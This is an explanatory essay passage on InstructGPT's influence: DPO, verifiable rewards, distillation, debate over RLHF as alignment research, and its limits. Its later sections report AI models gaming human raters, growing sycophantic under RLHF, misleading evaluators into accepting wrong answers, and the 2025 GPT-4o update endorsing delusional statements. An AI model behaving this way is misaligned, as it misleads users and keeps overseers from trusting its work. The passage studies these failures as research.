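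ChatGPT's popularity is a separate influence from the InstructGPT paper. It can't explain Anthropic's first RLHF paper or Sparrow, which both came out before ChatGPT. Constitutional AI appeared only weeks after ChatGPT, too soon for ChatGPT to have prompted the research. With Llama 2, however, Meta explicitly set out to match ChatGPT and other products. OpenAI had disclosed so little about ChatGPT's training that the InstructGPT paper was the obvious place to look for details. Meta probably built Llama 2 in large part because of ChatGPT and drew some of its methods from the paper.

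Citation counts can't separate these influences, and they vary widely by index. The InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, had 19,484 citations in a May 2026 copy of one online listing but only 4,260 in another. Paper Digest's March 2026 ranking placed the paper first in influence among those from the NeurIPS 2022 conference, ahead of the paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

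These figures show that researchers mention the paper very often. Anthropic's citation, which mostly explains how its work differed, counts the same as Meta's, which credits the paper for a formula. The figures also include researchers who cited InstructGPT because ChatGPT had made the subject popular.

### Llama 3 and training without PPO

For Llama 3, Meta replaced PPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) as the last training step. Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced DPO in 2023. It trains a model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) still cites the InstructGPT paper for the general idea of aligning a model with human feedback.

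It starts from a mathematical fact about InstructGPT's objective, leaving aside the term for pretraining text. Suppose a model maximizes its reward minus the KL penalty. Then its probability of giving an answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives:

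$$r(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)} + c(x)$$

As before, π_φ is the model in training and π_0 the model it started from. The term c(x) depends only on the prompt. In other words, one can read a reward off the model's own probabilities: an answer has a high reward if the model has become more likely to give it. The ranking loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so c(x) cancels out:

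$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(b\mid x)}{\pi_0(b\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss on any pair is about 0.69. If the model then becomes twice as likely to give the preferred answer and half as likely to give the rejected one, the difference between the logarithms is about 1.39. With a β of 0.1, the value Meta used, the implied probability that a labeler would choose the preferred answer is only 53%, so training continues to move the probabilities of the two answers apart.

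DPO's loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers. A model can therefore lower the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. To counter this, Meta added a second term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely. DPO also learns from existing answers, which may come to differ from what the model now writes, so Meta collected new comparisons from its latest models in each of six rounds.

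For Llama 3, Meta found that DPO took less computation than PPO for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta still used a reward model in each round to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, and it used the selected answers for supervised fine-tuning before applying DPO. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) contrasts Llama 3 with model families that use RLHF. This is fair as a description of the algorithm, but Llama 3's feedback still came from people comparing answers.

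### Replacing human judgment with automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can replace human judgments of which answer is better. It can compare a math answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result of such a check as the reward. The Allen Institute for AI named the approach in 2024 with its Tülu 3 models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

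*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Mellum 2's developers chose RLVR over RLHF because every prompt in their reinforcement learning data had an unambiguous automatic check, so a learned reward model would only have added noise. They used a variant of GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. PPO instead normally trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect.

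A condolence letter or career advice has no answer key to check against, so developers have kept learned rewards for such tasks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a system that uses checkers for logic, code and science questions and a reward model for tasks with no definite answer. The reward model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. Its developers trained it on preference pairs, using a loss similar to the one for reward models like InstructGPT's.

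The chip company NVIDIA had divided training in a similar way a year earlier. According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), it first trained its models to reason about science, then used RLHF to make them more helpful and better at conversation. Google kept all three of the original stages for Gemini 2.5. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, with more computing power for the last and a new focus on verifiable rewards and rewards from other models. Google still measured success partly by human preference, reporting that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than its predecessor on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

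### Merging specialists into one model

Several developers now train a separate specialist model for each kind of skill and then combine them. The simplest methods are averaging the specialists' parameters or fine-tuning one model on each subject in turn. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), these methods often produce a "see-saw effect", in which improving one skill damages another.

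Its developers used multi-teacher on-policy distillation instead. A student model writes an answer to a prompt, and the specialist model for that subject acts as its teacher. At each token, the teacher provides its own probabilities for the possible next tokens, or only for the one the student chose. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by reducing the KL divergence between them. InstructGPT also used KL divergence, but to keep a model close to its starting point. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas InstructGPT's reward model gave a single score for a whole answer.

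The number of specialists varies. KAT-Coder-V2.5 has five, mostly for programming and work with software tools. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve. Adding teachers doesn't have to add much computation to each training step, because only one teacher evaluates each answer. But the student may forget skills that no teacher covers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes how NVIDIA addressed this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as an extra teacher for those skills.

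This last stage can work without a reward model. Solar Open 2's only training objective was to match its teachers, and the Motif 3 team turned off even the automatic checks. Any human preferences then have to reach the student through its teachers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two specialists, one for reasoning and multi-step tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Human preferences might enter through the second, since OpenAI and Anthropic first collected human rankings for those qualities. These reports don't show how much OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still rely on such rankings for their newest models.

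## Was InstructGPT alignment research?

OpenAI's alignment team built InstructGPT to make GPT-3 do what its users wanted, and in that sense it was alignment research. Most critics accept this, but object that the models learned to follow a narrow group's wishes, or that the work sped up AI development more than it made AI safer. They also doubt that a method based on human approval can keep working once models do things people can't judge.

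### OpenAI's case

On launch day, Kahn (2022) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* that OpenAI had announced significant progress on getting AI systems to do what humans want. OpenAI's argument started from GPT-3's training objective, next-word prediction, which Ouyang and colleagues called misaligned. On this view, GPT-3's tendencies to invent facts and ignore instructions were alignment failures, and making the model bigger would not necessarily fix them.

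Ouyang and colleagues also argued that alignment researchers should work on existing systems. Earlier research had mostly been theoretical or had used small artificial tasks and academic datasets. InstructGPT was OpenAI's first use of its alignment research in a product, and the team learned from real customers' prompts what worked and what didn't. The team conceded that researchers who work this way don't directly face problems that arise only with systems smarter than people. But several proposals for aligning such systems build on RLHF, including debate, in which AIs argue against each other before a human judge.

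In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues addressed the objection that any company tunes its models for its customers. They wrote that companies usually fine-tune on human data to do well at their own use case, whereas this project aimed to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. The distinction is only one of purpose, since the training itself could be identical.

In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeff Wu called RLHF "a core building block" for later methods but did not expect it to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. RLHF relies on people judging a model's work accurately. People can check most of what OpenAI's customers ask for, but they can't find every flaw in a large codebase, and a model might learn to tell them what they want to hear. The three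 planned to train models that help people evaluate other models, and eventually models that do alignment research. They warned that if AI progress came in sudden jumps, most lessons from InstructGPT might not carry over.

The argument that alignment takes few resources had rested mainly on compute, but they also noted that InstructGPT had needed only about 20,000 hours of human feedback. If the 40 or so labelers did all of it, they averaged roughly 500 hours each.

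Ouyang gave a similar account to Arize in early 2023, saying that the alignment team wanted to make models "more in line with what we want" and that better performance was sometimes a side effect. Ouyang expected human judgment to become a bottleneck. If a model reviewed a programmer's code, a contractor might need a very long time to judge whether the review was good, or might be unable to judge it at all. People would therefore need AI systems to help them evaluate other AI systems.

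This forecast has mostly held up. Models now review code and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. A contractor can't check that work in a few minutes. Developers have handed much of the judging to other models, as in Constitutional AI, or to automatic checks. Ouyang spoke of helping human judges, but many of these methods replace them.

### Whose intentions did the models follow?

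Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the InstructGPT models follow the preferences of "a specific group of people" and not human values in general. The models learned from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom had been admitted from a waitlist that began with the company's own employees. A customer might also want something that is bad for the people using its product, such as a chatbot that keeps them online as long as possible.

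The labelers often disagreed. To save money, the team collected only one labeler's ranking for most sets of answers, so it often couldn't tell where they disagreed.

Ouyang and colleagues replied that they were only showing that the technique could align a model to a chosen group, not claiming to have chosen the right one. They thought no model could satisfy everyone at once, and suggested training models that users could adjust to different groups' values. Lowe told Arize that he wanted to move beyond "aligning to the average labeler", and that OpenAI didn't want to be "the moral dictator of what's right". This answer is fair for a research paper but weaker for a product, and OpenAI had already made models trained on the same feedback the default for its API customers.

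InstructGPT also usually obeyed harmful requests, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps its greatest limitation. By their own standard of "helpful, honest, and harmless", InstructGPT was only partly aligned. In its defense, they pointed out that harm depends on context, since a developer might want toxic text as training data for another system. They said the same method could teach a model to refuse, and OpenAI later used it that way for ChatGPT. Until then, OpenAI relied on reviewing customers' applications before they went live, offering content filters and monitoring for misuse.

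### Did RLHF speed up the race?

Some people who worry about advanced AI think the success of RLHF did harm. They argue that models that follow instructions are easier to sell, which brings in money for building stronger models and leaves less time to make those models safe. Christiano, who wrote the original proposal for InstructGPT, responded to them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

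He mainly argued that researchers have to build the basic solution before they can make progress on harder problems. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong if someone did. A working version let people study its failures instead of guessing at them. More ambitious proposals such as debate also need the basic solution's central component, a reward learned from human judgments.

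Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by only a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He also doubted that holding RLHF back would have gained much time, because he thought people would have underestimated language models for longer and then moved faster once they noticed their mistake. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to being dangerous, because only those will show the failures that matter.

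He also responded to the complaint that RLHF hides problems by training away their visible symptoms. He said that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that developers who lacked it would have used cruder fixes rather than deeper ones.

The critic who credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success wasn't persuaded. He argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models, and that other companies weren't close to doing the same. Apart from Anthropic, which had hired many of the same people, he knew of no other lab focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. This overlooks DeepMind's Sparrow, though Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Sparrow, had also come from OpenAI's RLHF team.

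Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner can matter a great deal, and that one has to weigh any harm against the benefits. But if timing matters for the benefits, it also matters for the harm, so the dispute is about how large each was.

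The positions moved somewhat closer on that point. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total AI investment in 2023 by 2–5%, and guessed that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. His critic thought this extra money would do several times more damage than ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly toward AGI. None of these guesses isolates the effect of InstructGPT, since the estimate of a few days covers Christiano's own early work and the estimate of weeks covers ChatGPT's release.

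### Answers that only look good

Labelers don't always approve of what is true or useful, so a model trained hard against a reward model can raise its score while its answers get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimization. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat image, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight, where it seemed to be grasping the object. Lowe, speaking to Arize, described the same risk for language models: "what you're literally optimizing is producing outputs that sound good to humans".

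One result can be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes it worse. They start from the same fact as DPO: ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Take a simplified case in which all answers that agree with a user's mistake get one score and all answers that correct it get another. If the starting model agrees with probability p, the trained model agrees with probability

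$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

where Δ is the agreeing answers' score minus the correcting answers' score, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, Δ is 0.5 and β is 0.25. Training then raises agreement to about 65%. If the correcting answers had the half-point lead instead, agreement would fall to about 3%. A modest bias in the reward can therefore become a large bias in behavior, in either direction.

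Shapira and colleagues then tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

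They also had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the winner more likely to repeat the mistake when the reward favored agreement, and less likely when it favored correction. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model. But the reward models favored correction on most questions, so RLHF doesn't have to increase sycophancy in every case.

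The evidence that RLHF teaches models to fool people is weaker. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that used PPO to train small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten for each program. After RLHF, these evaluators approved more of the models' work, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong outputs they accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points in one version of the story task and by 18.3 points for programs.

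In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious bugs in this setup. The training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained, and the reward model didn't see the stories at all. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the story task with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't rerun the other versions or repeat the tests with people, so the original result is in serious doubt but not refuted. They agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

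OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the new version endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because users in a small trial liked it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight.

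This episode is good evidence that optimizing for approval can go wrong, but weaker evidence against InstructGPT's training method. ChatGPT's users rated answers to their own messages, whereas InstructGPT's labelers followed written instructions and mostly ranked answers to other people's prompts. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this difference matters, because someone who rates answers to their own question probably believes any mistake in it.

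### Which faults can better RLHF fix?

Casper and colleagues call a fault tractable if developers could fix it while still using RLHF, and fundamental if a full solution would require a different method. They admit that the line between the two is soft. These are some of their examples:

| Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|
| Labelers don't represent the wider population | One reward function can't represent a diverse society |
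| Labelers make careless mistakes | People can't judge work on difficult tasks well |
| Labelers see only part of what matters | Models can mislead people into approving bad answers |
| Training makes a model's answers less varied | Models can fail in new situations even if every reward in training was correct |

Even if OpenAI had hired a broader group of labelers, a single reward model would still have favored the majority wherever the labelers disagreed. Rankings also don't record how much better one answer is than another. In an example from Casper and colleagues, labelers always value one kind of answer at 1. They value another kind at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merits in the rest and value it at 0. They will prefer the first kind 60% of the time, even though they value the second at 4 on average.

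Difficult tasks are a more serious problem for RLHF's future. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. AI assistance of the kind Ouyang wanted can help. Leike, Schulman and Wu reported that when a model wrote critiques of summaries, people found 50% more flaws on average. They also warned that such help can amplify the assistant's biases.

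Developers can reduce sycophancy without giving up RLHF. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training won't make a model more sycophantic if developers subtract the right penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a mistake. In the worked example above, the penalty would be 0.5, which cancels the agreeing answers' lead. In practice, developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's errors.

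Casper and colleagues recommend combining RLHF with other safety measures that are unlikely to fail in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI similarly wrote that alignment techniques "are not a panacea" and should be one tool among several.

### How "alignment" came to name a training step

Ouyang and colleagues used "alignment" to mean both the goal of a model that does what people intend and the training meant to achieve it, as in "alignment tax". Later papers often use the word for the training alone. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, describes a method that needs only good-or-bad labels as a way to "align the model with human preferences". Shapira and colleagues write of "modern alignment pipelines" in a paper about how such training can make models less truthful. Even Lowe told Arize that companies were "aligning" models for very specific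 use cases, the kind of tuning that the InstructGPT paper's footnote had distinguished from alignment research.

This usage is risky because people may call a model aligned based on how a company trained it, regardless of how it behaves. Christiano objected to the "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. He wanted researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure, such as a model that has information it doesn't give its users. Casper and colleagues similarly called for a critical look at how RLHF as an alignment strategy relates to RLHF as an engineering tool.

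InstructGPT passes Christiano's test for the failures it addressed, since he thought RLHF was a valuable way to fix basic problems common in pretrained models. It helped much less with the case he especially wanted people to study, where human judges can't easily tell whether an answer is correct.

OpenAI now describes how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec, which it called its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). In versions from 2025, OpenAI set out a chain of command in which its own rules came before developers' instructions, which came before users'. It also wanted models to consider both the wording of an instruction and the intent behind it. This is close to what Ouyang and colleagues meant in 2022 by following users' explicit and implicit intentions. But InstructGPT usually did what it was told even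 when that was harmful, while OpenAI now wants its models to stay within firm boundaries that it sets.
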